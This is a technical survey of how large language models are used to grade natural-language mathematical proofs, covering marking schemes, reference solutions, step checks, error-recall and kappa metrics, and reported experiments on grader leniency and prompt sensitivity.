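# Designing graders for natural-language mathematical proofs: marking schemes, reference solutions, step checks and overall verdicts

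## What a proof grader is asked to do and how its mistakes are counted

A mathematical proof is an argument, written in prose and symbols, that establishes a statement if every part of the argument holds. A proof grader is a large language model that reads such an argument and returns either a verdict (accept or reject) or a mark. Researchers use proof graders to compare models that write proofs, to pick one attempt out of many, and to reward a model in training. Human experts can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and language models now produce more long proofs than experts can easily read.

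### Why a correct final answer is not enough

Many tests of mathematical ability in language models compare a final answer with a stored one, which a short program can do. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why this does not work for proofs. The simpler one is that many proof problems have no final answer to compare. For example, Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed d when n is odd and large enough.

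Other problems do have an answer, but getting it right is little evidence that the solution is correct. Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1. A contestant can guess that from a few small cases, and the hard part is ruling out every other pair. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, and that a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

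How often this happens depends on the model. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects over 5,000 model-written proofs of more than 1,000 problems, each judged correct or incorrect by a human. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Newer models have overtaken both of these 2025 models, but the difference between their losses means that no fixed discount converts a score on answers into a score on proofs.

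A proof assistant can check a proof mechanically and exactly once someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. The translation is difficult, as Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanPRM*.

### What goes in and what comes out

Every proof grader receives a problem and a candidate proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "Blind" setting, in which the grader has only these, from a "Full" setting, in which it also has a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme (a list of what earns and loses points on that problem). The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, supplies the problem, a marking scheme and the proof. It instructs the grader to put mathematical validity first, then any constraints in the problem, then the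 fit with the marking scheme.

A grader usually outputs either a binary verdict or a whole number from 0 to 7, the scale used by the IMO and several other competitions, on which 7 means a complete and rigorous proof. Some graders use a coarser version of this scale. Luong and colleagues convert four ratings to marks: "correct" is 7, "almost" 6, "partial" 1 and "incorrect" 0. A grader limited to these four marks cannot exactly match a human mark of 3 or 4, so even one that always chose the right rating would have an average error of 3.9% on IMO-GradingBench, their set of 1,000 human-graded solutions.

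Turning a mark into a verdict requires a pass mark, which varies between papers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, count a proof as correct only if it earned all 7 points. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, also accept a 6 on one of their datasets. A proof with one small flaw can therefore be counted as correct in one paper and incorrect in another, even when the graders agree about the mathematics.

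### Four proofs of one small theorem

Four short proofs of a simple theorem, that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, help to show what is easy and hard for graders.

- Proof A factorises: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.
- Proof B works through remainders. The remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder r that n leaves. For r = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the value of r³ − r is 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, and 6 divides each of these.
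- Proof C is proof B without the case r = 5. It lists five values, finds that 6 divides each, and concludes that the statement holds for every n.
- Proof D factorises as A does, then says that one of the three factors is even and a different one is divisible by 3, so that 6 divides the product.

A and B are valid. In C each calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow because the proof omits numbers that leave remainder 5 when divided by 6, such as 5 and 11. D contains a false sentence, which fails exactly when n is a multiple of 6. At n = 6, for example, the factors are 5, 6 and 7, and the only even factor is also the only multiple of 3. A grader that tests the sentence only on n = 1 to 5 finds nothing wrong. The theorem still holds at n = 6, where the product is 210. A grader that checked only the conclusion would pass all four proofs.

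Gaps like C's are common in practice. *LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system that uses Lean to check natural-language proofs, reports an expert review of 137 proofs from its user studies. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete.

One added line would repair C, and D needs only A's remark about common factors in place of the word "different". Whether such a proof should fail is partly a matter of convention. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, which a minor correction or some added justification can fix. A lenient marker might consider D's error recoverable. What follows uses the strict convention that only a complete proof passes, so C and D both count as flawed.

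### Three ways to build a grader

In the simplest design, the model reads the problem and the whole proof and gives one overall verdict, without a marking scheme or reference solution. C contains five correct calculations and a true conclusion, so such a grader has to notice that something is missing. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) show a failure of this kind in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B read an olympiad proof with an incomplete case analysis, made up the missing justification, and accepted the proof.

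A grader may be given a marking scheme or a reference solution to compare the proof with. The scheme lists checkpoints with points, deductions, and items that earn nothing. The reference solution shows one correct route, though there may be others. Luong and colleagues gave their ProofAutoGrader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both a reference solution and grading guidelines. For the small theorem, a scheme modelled on A might award points for the factorisation, the even factor, the multiple of 3 and the final inference to 6. This would direct the grader's attention to where D goes wrong. But B is valid and passes none of these checkpoints, so the grader also needs a way to give credit for a different method.

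In a step check, the grader judges each step or passage separately and then combines the judgements. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a version with two prompts. The first has the model split the proof into steps, and the second has it judge them one at a time, with the current step highlighted. The proof passes only if every step does. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, uses the same acceptance rule but requires the model to write out each step in finer detail and to support any outside theorem it relies on. Step checks suit D because its false sentence can be judged on its own and refuted with a single counterexample. They work less well for C, where all five calculations pass and the grader finds the gap only if it treats "so this holds for every n" as a separate step and checks it against the list of cases above.

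Some graders also combine these designs. The grader in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) is given a reference solution and checks the proof passage by passage, but its instructions allow other methods, reordered steps and valid shortcuts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a model to label every step and give an overall verdict, with zero reward whenever the verdict contradicts the labels.

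### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A grader that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways: it can accept a flawed proof or reject a valid one. Suppose that human experts have already sorted a set of proofs into valid and flawed. Write $V_a$ and $V_r$ for the numbers of valid proofs that the grader accepts and rejects, and $F_a$ and $F_r$ for the same numbers among the flawed proofs. Three measures do most of the work:

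$$\text{error recall} = \frac{F_r}{F_r + F_a}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{V_r}{V_r + V_a}$$

$$\text{precision of acceptance} = \frac{V_a}{V_a + F_a}$$

Error recall is the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Precision of acceptance is the share of accepted proofs that are valid. The system in *LeanSide* marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, giving it a false rejection rate of 15/56, or 27%.

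Error recall and the false rejection rate each mean little alone, because a grader can get a perfect score on the first by rejecting every proof and on the second by accepting every proof. Many papers therefore combine error recall with the share of valid proofs accepted, which is one minus the false rejection rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which penalizes an imbalance between them more heavily. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. This gives it a balanced accuracy of about 67% and a balanced F1 of about 54%.

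Another weakness of error recall is that it counts a rejection as correct whatever the grader's reason. A grader that rejected D because it judged the factorisation wrong would score as well as one that found the false sentence. Kong and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the graders' explanations with expert annotations. When a rejection counted only if its explanation was also correct, error recall for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

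Papers on proof grading define the same terms differently. Mahdavi and colleagues use "recall" for the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, so a recall near 100% in their paper does not show that the grader finds errors. Huang and colleagues call error recall the "true negative rate", and they use "false negative" for a valid proof that the grader rejects. Naik and colleagues, like Sun, use "false negative" for the opposite mistake, accepting a flawed proof. This report uses "error recall" only for flawed proofs and never uses "recall" alone.

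### When valid proofs are rare

Error recall and the false rejection rate describe how a grader treats flawed proofs and valid proofs taken separately. Precision of acceptance depends as well on how many of each there are. If a share $\pi$ of the proofs is valid, $R$ is the error recall and $q$ the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{precision of acceptance} = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)(1-R)}.$$

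Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 21.1%, and had an error recall of 73.3%. The table applies those rates to two hypothetical batches of 20,000 proofs to show how strong the dependence is.

| | Half the proofs valid | 5% of the proofs valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs in the batch | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed proofs in the batch | 10,000 | 19,000 |
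| Valid proofs accepted | 7,890 | 789 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 2,670 | 5,073 |
| Precision of acceptance | 74.7% | 13.5% |

Both columns describe the same grader, but about three in four accepted proofs are valid in the left column and fewer than one in seven in the right. To reach 90% precision in the right column without rejecting more valid proofs, the grader would need an error recall of about 99.5%.

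Kong and colleagues deliberately kept plausible proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so a grader may well do better on an ordinary batch. Better rates raise precision, but it can still be low when few proofs are valid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on IMO-GradingBench, where about 30% of the proofs are fully correct. If that grader accepted 85.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.4% of flawed ones, its precision would be only 23.5% on a batch with 5% valid proofs.

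Such batches are plausible, because people most want graders for problems that models seldom solve. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI-driven screening of 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. After human experts evaluated the results, 13 conjectures counted as addressed, and 8 of those already had solutions in the literature. These figures count conjectures rather than proofs, but they give a sense of how few successes such a screening can produce.

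Mahdavi and colleagues observed this effect twice. On a set of competition proofs, few of which were valid, a Qwen3 model with a general-purpose prompt accepted 99.89% of the valid proofs, but only 18.28% of the proofs it accepted were valid. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It accepted 7, all of which contained critical errors, so its precision in accepting proofs was zero. Its accuracy was still 85.4% because it was right about the other 41.

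### Measuring marks out of 7

With marks instead of verdicts, the size of a mistake matters, and so does its direction. Let $y_i$ be the human mark for proof $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the grader's mark, and $m$ the number of proofs. The two basic measures are

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\hat{y}_i - y_i).$$

Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the grader's mark and the human mark. Bias is the average difference with its sign kept, so a positive value means that the grader is too generous. A grader with a bias near zero can still make large errors, because marks that are too high cancel marks that are too low. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme had almost no bias (−0.008), but its marks were off by about one point on average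 (a mean absolute error of 0.964).

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It compares two averages of squared differences. The first, $D$, pairs each human mark with the grader's mark for the same proof. The second, $D_{\text{chance}}$, pairs each human mark with every mark the grader gave, which is what to expect if the grader handed out the same marks in random order:

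$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (\hat{y}_k - y_i)^2, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Because the differences are squared, an error of four points counts sixteen times as much as an error of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected if the marks were shuffled at random, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Human markers do not agree perfectly with each other either.

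Some invented marks for the four proofs show how the measures can pull apart.

| Proof | Human mark | Grader's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The mean absolute error is only 1 point and the bias is +0.5, but with 7 as the pass mark the grader accepts A and C and rejects B and D, so error recall, the false rejection rate and precision of acceptance are all 50%. Kappa is 0.05, hardly better than assigning the same four marks at random. If we add four hopeless attempts that the human and the grader both mark 0, the mean absolute error halves and kappa rises to 0.94, although the grader still passes C and fails B. A high kappa may therefore reflect the spread of quality in the sample more than the grader's ability to tell a complete proof from a nearly complete one.

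## Giving the whole proof one overall verdict

A grader that gives one overall verdict needs only one prompt and one call to a model. The prompt contains the problem, the proof, and general instructions that stay the same for every problem. The model writes an explanation and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The design needs no marking scheme or reference solution, so it also works on problems that nobody has solved. The drawback is that the model must work out for itself what a complete proof of each statement needs.

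The grading instructions can be very short. In one prompt that Naik and colleagues adapted from IMO-GradingBench, a solution is correct if and only if it is logically sound and reaches the correct final answer. The model has to explain any flaw, but everything else is left to its judgement.

### What the instructions have to settle

Experienced markers share conventions about how much a proof may leave out, which theorems it may cite without proof, and how much a small slip matters. A model may have learned some version of these conventions, but not necessarily the one the human markers used. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts that treat these questions very differently. "General Summary" is a general-purpose prompt adapted from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions. "OPC" comes from the Open Proof Corpus. "GIMO" comes from an agent Yichen Huang and Lin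 Yang built to solve the 2025 IMO problems with Gemini.

| | General Summary | OPC | GIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | No rule | A skipped step may pass if it follows with little work. A step called trivial fails if it is not obvious, and so does a missing heavy calculation. | Every step needs rigorous justification |
| Outside theorems | No rule | Only well-known results, such as those with a Wikipedia article | No rule |
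| Small slips | Any error ends the check | An easily repaired slip costs about one point, and the proof can still pass | A calculation error counts as a critical error |

The OPC prompt also counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) still includes this rule in its instructions to GPT-5.4 for judging correctness. The rule can conflict with the labels in a test set. On the dataset where Mahdavi and colleagues set the pass mark at 6, a grader that followed the OPC prompt perfectly would accept a 5-point proof and lose precision.

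GIMO tells the model to verify the proof without repairing it, and to classify every problem it finds as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning, so the model must skip all later steps that depend on it but still check independent parts, such as other cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The model notes the gap, assumes the conclusion and continues checking, so that an early gap does not hide a worse error later. A proof with gaps still does not count as correct.

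Such rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. For example, Proof C from the small theorem above checks only five of the six possible remainders. It fails under GIMO because its conclusion does not follow from the five cases. The OPC prompt supports either verdict. It lists a missed edge case as a one-point slip if the case is easy to prove, and the missing case here takes one line. But it also fails proofs that generalise from a pattern without proving the relevant properties, and concluding "for every n" from five remainders reasonably fits that description.

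### The same model can be lenient or severe

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the three prompts on 429 competition proofs that human experts had marked out of 7. They took the majority of five judgements on each proof and averaged the results over 32 repetitions. They report precision of acceptance and the share of valid proofs accepted. Their accuracy figures for two graders imply that about 22% of the proofs (94 of the 429) were valid, which makes it possible to calculate error recall.

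| Model | Prompt | Valid proofs accepted | Error recall (calculated) | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 79% | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 26% | over 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 87% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 91% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 56% | 95% | 76% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General Summary | 82% | 62% | 38% |
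| GLM-4.5-Air | OPC | 89% | 66% | 42% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GIMO | 61% | 94% | 73% |

GPT-OSS-120B rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs with the OPC prompt and about three quarters with the GIMO prompt, although only the wording differed. The stricter GIMO prompt rejected roughly 25 more flawed proofs, but also roughly 49 more valid ones. Whether it is the better choice depends on the share of valid proofs in the batch. If only 5% were valid and the rejection rates stayed the same, precision would be about 34% with OPC and 78% with GIMO, although the GIMO figure relies on an error recall estimated from only one or two accepted flawed proofs.

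The prompts differ in more than strictness. With OPC, all three models accepted more of the valid proofs and rejected more of the flawed ones than they did with General Summary. Clear conventions seem to help a grader tell valid proofs from flawed ones, as well as shift its threshold. How strict a prompt is also depends on the model. Under GIMO, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 26% of the valid proofs, while GLM-4.5-Air accepted 61%.

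Smaller changes of wording mattered much less on these proofs. Two variants of GIMO left GPT-OSS-120B's acceptance of valid proofs at 26% to 27%. With five other prompts, its precision stayed between 75% and 79% and its acceptance of valid proofs between 70% and 75%. But on a second set of 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 45% of the valid proofs with the original GIMO and about 55% with either variant.

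GIMO also requires a detailed log that assesses the proof step by step, so it is partly a step check. The model still reads the whole proof in one call and gives one verdict, and it can use a later passage to make sense of an earlier one. Naik and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step format makes the prompt so strict, because a model checking single steps may miss the wider structure that resolves an apparent inconsistency. This can be only part of the explanation, since General Summary also has the model review each step in order, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 67% of the valid proofs with it. The demand for rigour at every step probably matters more, but neither comparison varies it separately from the log.

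### Newer models still depend on the wording

Naik and colleagues repeated the comparison in April 2026 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models. They used GIMO, the short prompt from IMO-GradingBench and a prompt with a general seven-point scale, on three sets of human-graded olympiad proofs. Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The choice of prompt again affected every model, and GIMO reduced accuracy the most. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, one of the strongest models in the test, had the largest drop in balanced accuracy, 27.3%. Under GIMO, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many valid ones.

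The smaller models differed from the two frontier models mainly in accepting more flawed proofs, at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average. Their false rejection rates were similar or lower, differing by only 1.1 points on average. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved the proof.

To test whether better instructions could prevent such mistakes, Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the actual error in each of 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had described the errors beforehand, using a reference solution and marking scheme. One of the resulting prompts uses the models' habit of filling gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. Another tells the model to presume the proof is incorrect and to reject it if it doubts any step. Even with this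 prompt, the model found the correct error in only 108 of the 140 proofs. The search had aimed only at finding errors, and the resulting prompts led the model to reject up to 37.3% of valid proofs.

To put all the useful advice into one prompt, Naik and colleagues merged a set of specialised prompts. Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the long merged prompt as with an ordinary one. Evidently, giving a model a longer list of things to check does not make it check them all with the same care in one reading.

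In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested how well models give proofs a mark out of 7. They used 48 proofs, made by planting errors in known solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. When the models saw only the problem and the proof, the best agreement with the human marks was a kappa of 0.53, against 0.76 between two experts. Earlier models tended to mark too high when they had no marking scheme, but surprisingly, several models here marked too low. The bias was −0.6 points for GPT-5, −1.0 for Kimi K2.5 and −1.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode. With the same prompt, Gemini 3 Pro had a bias of +1.6. The set is small and its errors are artificial, but the biases differ by up to three points, so we can't assume that an overall verdict will be lenient, and we can't correct every model by the same amount.

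### Training a judge on human verdicts

If a model's severity depends so heavily on its prompt, training might give it a more stable standard. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high reward. They trained Qwen3-30B on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus training set, which has about 3,000. The model wrote 16 judgements of each proof. A judgement was rewarded if its verdict matched the human label, and training reinforced judgements whose reward was above their group's average. Only the verdict counted, so a correct rejection made for the wrong reason received the same reward as one that identified the actual error.

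They tested the result on the 204 competition proofs and on a set of solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of the solutions to each of these 19 problems have the right final answer. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so a grader that follows the mathematics should rarely accept one. A grader that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%.

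| Prompt | Training | Competition proofs: valid proofs accepted | Competition proofs: precision | Answer problems: right-answer solutions accepted | Answer problems: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC | Before | almost 100% | 22.9% | 67.4% | 60.4% |
| OPC | After | 94.6% | 54.0% | 17.2% | 62.6% |
| GIMO | Before | 87.1% | 57.6% | 15.5% | 64.9% |
| GIMO | After | 95.8% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 66.3% |

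Training reduced the difference in precision between the two prompts on the competition proofs from about 35 points to about 4. With the OPC prompt, precision more than doubled, while the model accepted slightly fewer valid proofs. But the untrained model with the GIMO prompt had already done as well on this set, so switching to that stricter prompt would have gained as much as training. On the 429 proofs from the earlier comparison, the trained model had a modest advantage. With OPC it accepted 66% of the valid proofs at a precision of 74%, whereas the untrained model with GIMO accepted 56% at 76%.

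Precision hardly changed on the answer problems. With the OPC prompt it rose by about 2 points, within the variation between repetitions. Because the set is balanced, the figures also show how often the grader accepted wrong answers. Before training, it accepted about 67% of the solutions with a right answer and 44% of those with a wrong one. After training, it accepted about 17% and 10%. It therefore accepted far fewer solutions overall but was little better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

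Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and to set its threshold better, without getting much better at checking the mathematics. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the numbers. The test on final answers could also miss some real progress, because it counts a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer, even through bad reasoning. A grader that learned to reject such solutions would accept fewer of the "correct" ones, which would lower its measured precision.

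The experiment also covers only one fairly small model and a few thousand labels, some of which are wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues expect that improving the checking of content would require harder proofs and longer training. Without further training, GPT-OSS-120B reached a precision of 86% on the same answer problems with the OPC prompt, so a stronger model can find errors in these solutions. The comparison overstates its ability, by an amount that depends on how easily it recognises its own mistakes, because it had written some of the solutions.

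### Seven flawed proofs that GPT-5 accepted

A strong model without special training can still accept proofs with fatal errors. For example, GPT-5 accepted 7 of the 48 attempts mentioned earlier, though all 48 were flawed. The weaker GPT-OSS had written 24 attempts for each of Problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting to save themselves the work of grading them. (The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%.) Neither showing GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking the majority of five judgements stopped it from accepting flawed proofs.

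One of the accepted proofs shows what such a mistake looks like. Problem 5 concerns the sum

$$\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k$$

and asks which positive integers $k$ make it divisible by $n+1$ whatever the positive integer $n$ may be. The answer is all even $k$, and the proof reaches it. Its argument that odd $k$ fail is sound. For even $k$, it interprets the sum as the number of tables of zeros and ones with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, in which every column contains equally many ones. It then has to show that $n+1$ divides this number.

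To do so, it places the $n$ rows of a table around a polygon with $n+1$ corners and puts a star on the remaining corner. Turning the polygon always moves the star, so the arrangements fall into groups of $n+1$, and $n+1$ divides their number. This step is correct, but the proof then claims that arrangements and tables correspond one to one, because reading clockwise from the star recovers the table. In fact, each table comes from $n+1$ arrangements, one for each position of the star. The divisibility is therefore automatic and implies nothing about the number of tables. For $n = 2$ and $k = 2$, for example, there are 6 tables and 18 arrangements.

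The argument must contain an error, because it never uses the fact that $k$ is even and so would work equally well for $k = 1$. With $k = 1$ and $n = 2$, the sum is 4, which is not divisible by 3, and the first half of the same proof shows that odd $k$ fail. GPT-5's explanation nevertheless included the sentence "The bijection and counting are clear". It also noted that the conclusion was correct, which is true but does not help to find the error.

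The sample covers only two problems, so the rate of 7 in 48 is at best a rough guide. The candidates were also unusual because they came from methods that generate many proofs and use a model to pick the most convincing, which may favour errors that models overlook. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but on Kong and colleagues' deliberately difficult proofs, the later GPT-5.5 still accepted more than a quarter of the flawed ones.

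### Asking for the verdict in stages

Another way to improve an overall judgement is to have the model make several passes over the whole proof before reaching it. Ma and colleagues tested two such workflows. Their graders also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, so the results may not carry over to a grader that sees only the proof.

In the two-step version, the model first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors. A second pass receives this output and gives a mark out of 7. The table compares the two-step version with a single pass.

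| Model | Mean absolute error, single pass | Mean absolute error, two steps | Bias, single pass | Bias, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.065 | −0.008 | −0.102 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.245 | +0.762 | +0.320 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.299 | +0.732 | +0.528 |

The two weaker graders improved a little and o3, the strongest, got worse. This may be because listing errors first lowered the marks of all three models, as the bias columns show. That would help the two models that had been too generous and hurt o3, whose marks were already right on average. Lower marks do not explain everything, because o3 and R1 both became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. The differences in mean absolute error are small compared with the uncertainty of the single-pass figures, which is about ±0.12 for o3 and almost ±0.2 for the others. Splitting the work between o3 and o4-mini gave a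 mean absolute error of 1.126, worse than o3 alone with either method.

In the three-step version, the model evaluates the proof, criticises its own evaluation, and then gives a final mark based on both. For o3, the mean absolute error fell from 1.107 after the first step to 1.055 after the criticism, and was 1.058 at the end, so the last step did not reduce the error further. o3 also became harsher, with a final bias of −0.231. For o4-mini, the error rose slightly, from 1.400 to 1.424, although its ranking of the proofs improved. Neither model's mean absolute error was as low at any stage as in its own single pass, which needs only one call.

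## Grading against a marking scheme or a reference solution

A marking scheme lists what a complete proof of a particular problem needs and specifies how many points to deduct for each shortcoming. A reference solution shows what one approach requires, but not how heavily to penalize mistakes. Either can go into the prompt with the proof, so the grader may still need only one model call.

### What a marking scheme contains

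The marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad has all the usual parts: checkpoints, deductions and items that earn no points.

In the problem, $P$ is a real polynomial of degree $n$ with no repeated roots and $P(0) \neq 0$. For some $k$ with $1 \le k < n$, every real polynomial $a_kx^k + \dots + a_1x + a_0$ that divides $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

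The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction. Keeping only $k+1$ of the roots reduces the problem to the case $n = k+1$. Leaving out one root at a time then gives $n$ polynomials that divide $P$, each of which must have a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients are not zero, so only $n-2$ positions remain for the zeros, and two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position $m$. These two have the form $(x+r_1)Q$ and $(x+r_2)Q$. If $b_m$ and $b_{m-1}$ are coefficients of $Q$, then

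$$r_1b_m + b_{m-1} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r_2b_m + b_{m-1} = 0.$$

Since $r_1 \neq r_2$, both coefficients are zero. The proof then concludes with the lemma that a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots.

The checkpoints follow this argument and add up to 7.

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce to $n = k+1$ and set up the argument, or prove the case $k = 1$ completely | 1 |
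| Find two polynomials with a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that $Q$ has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove the lemma (1 point for a partial proof) | 2 |

The scheme caps the total at 6 if the solver does not justify the reduction, at 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the solution stops after the second checkpoint. It deducts one point for a minor gap, such as never using $r_1 \neq r_2$, and gives no credit for naming a theorem, trying particular polynomials, or noting that the roots are not zero.

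A cap limits the total instead of subtracting from it. A solver who does everything except fully prove the lemma earns 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, which the cap reduces to 5. The cap at 3 usually changes nothing, since the first two checkpoints are worth 3 points together, but it stops a grader from adding credit for plausible remarks about how the proof might continue.

Schemes by human experts can look quite different from model-written ones. One prompt that Ma and colleagues tested includes a scheme by Evan Chen, who writes them for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad (USEMO). The problem is to determine whether infinitely many integers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. Under his scheme, a solution that does not overcome the main difficulty earns at most 2 points, because partial credits are not added together. An expert who reviewed the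 model-written schemes remarked that their checkpoints tended to add up to 7 points, unlike those in the contest schemes available for comparison.

### A scheme for the small theorem

The following scheme, in the same format, is for the statement that 6 divides $n^3 - n$. It has two chains of checkpoints, one for each method in the valid proofs A and B. The marker uses only the chain that gives the higher total.

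| Chain | Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Write $n^3 - n$ as a product of three consecutive integers | 1 |
| Factorisation | State that one of them is even | 1 |
| Factorisation | State that one of them is a multiple of 3 | 2 |
| Factorisation | Conclude that 6 divides the product because 2 and 3 have no common factor (1 point if the reason given fails for some $n$) | 3 |
| Remainders | Show that only the remainder of $n$ on division by 6 matters | 3 |
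| Remainders | Check all six remainders (1 point if one is missing) | 4 |

An argument that relies on a false general statement scores at most 5 in total. Checking a few values of $n$ without a general argument earns no credit.

Proof D factorises the expression and says that one factor is even and a different one is divisible by 3. It earns 1 + 1 + 2 points for the first three checkpoints. Its final inference relies on the two factors being different, which is false at $n = 6$, so it earns 1 of the last 3 points and 5 in total. The cap doesn't change that mark. Proof C, which omits one remainder, earns 3 + 1 = 4 points on the other chain. Proofs A and B each earn 7 points.

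If the scheme subtracted 2 points for a false statement instead of capping the total, D would lose points twice for one mistake and end up with 3. Ma and colleagues saw their best grader penalise mistakes twice in this way. On a 2022 Putnam problem, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression, and the grader gave it far too low a mark.

The scheme points the grader to the last inference and states the reason that should appear there, but the grader still has to notice that D gives a different reason and that this reason can fail. A grader that accepts D's sentence can tick all four checkpoints and award 7 points.

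### Having a model write the scheme

Partial credit is subjective and inconsistent without a clear marking scheme, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues explain in their conference slides. Competitions typically do not publish their schemes, so for *MathArena* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform of that name, expert markers wrote schemes meant to resemble the real ones. Writing schemes by hand takes a lot of work, so Ma and colleagues had a model write one from each problem and its official solution.

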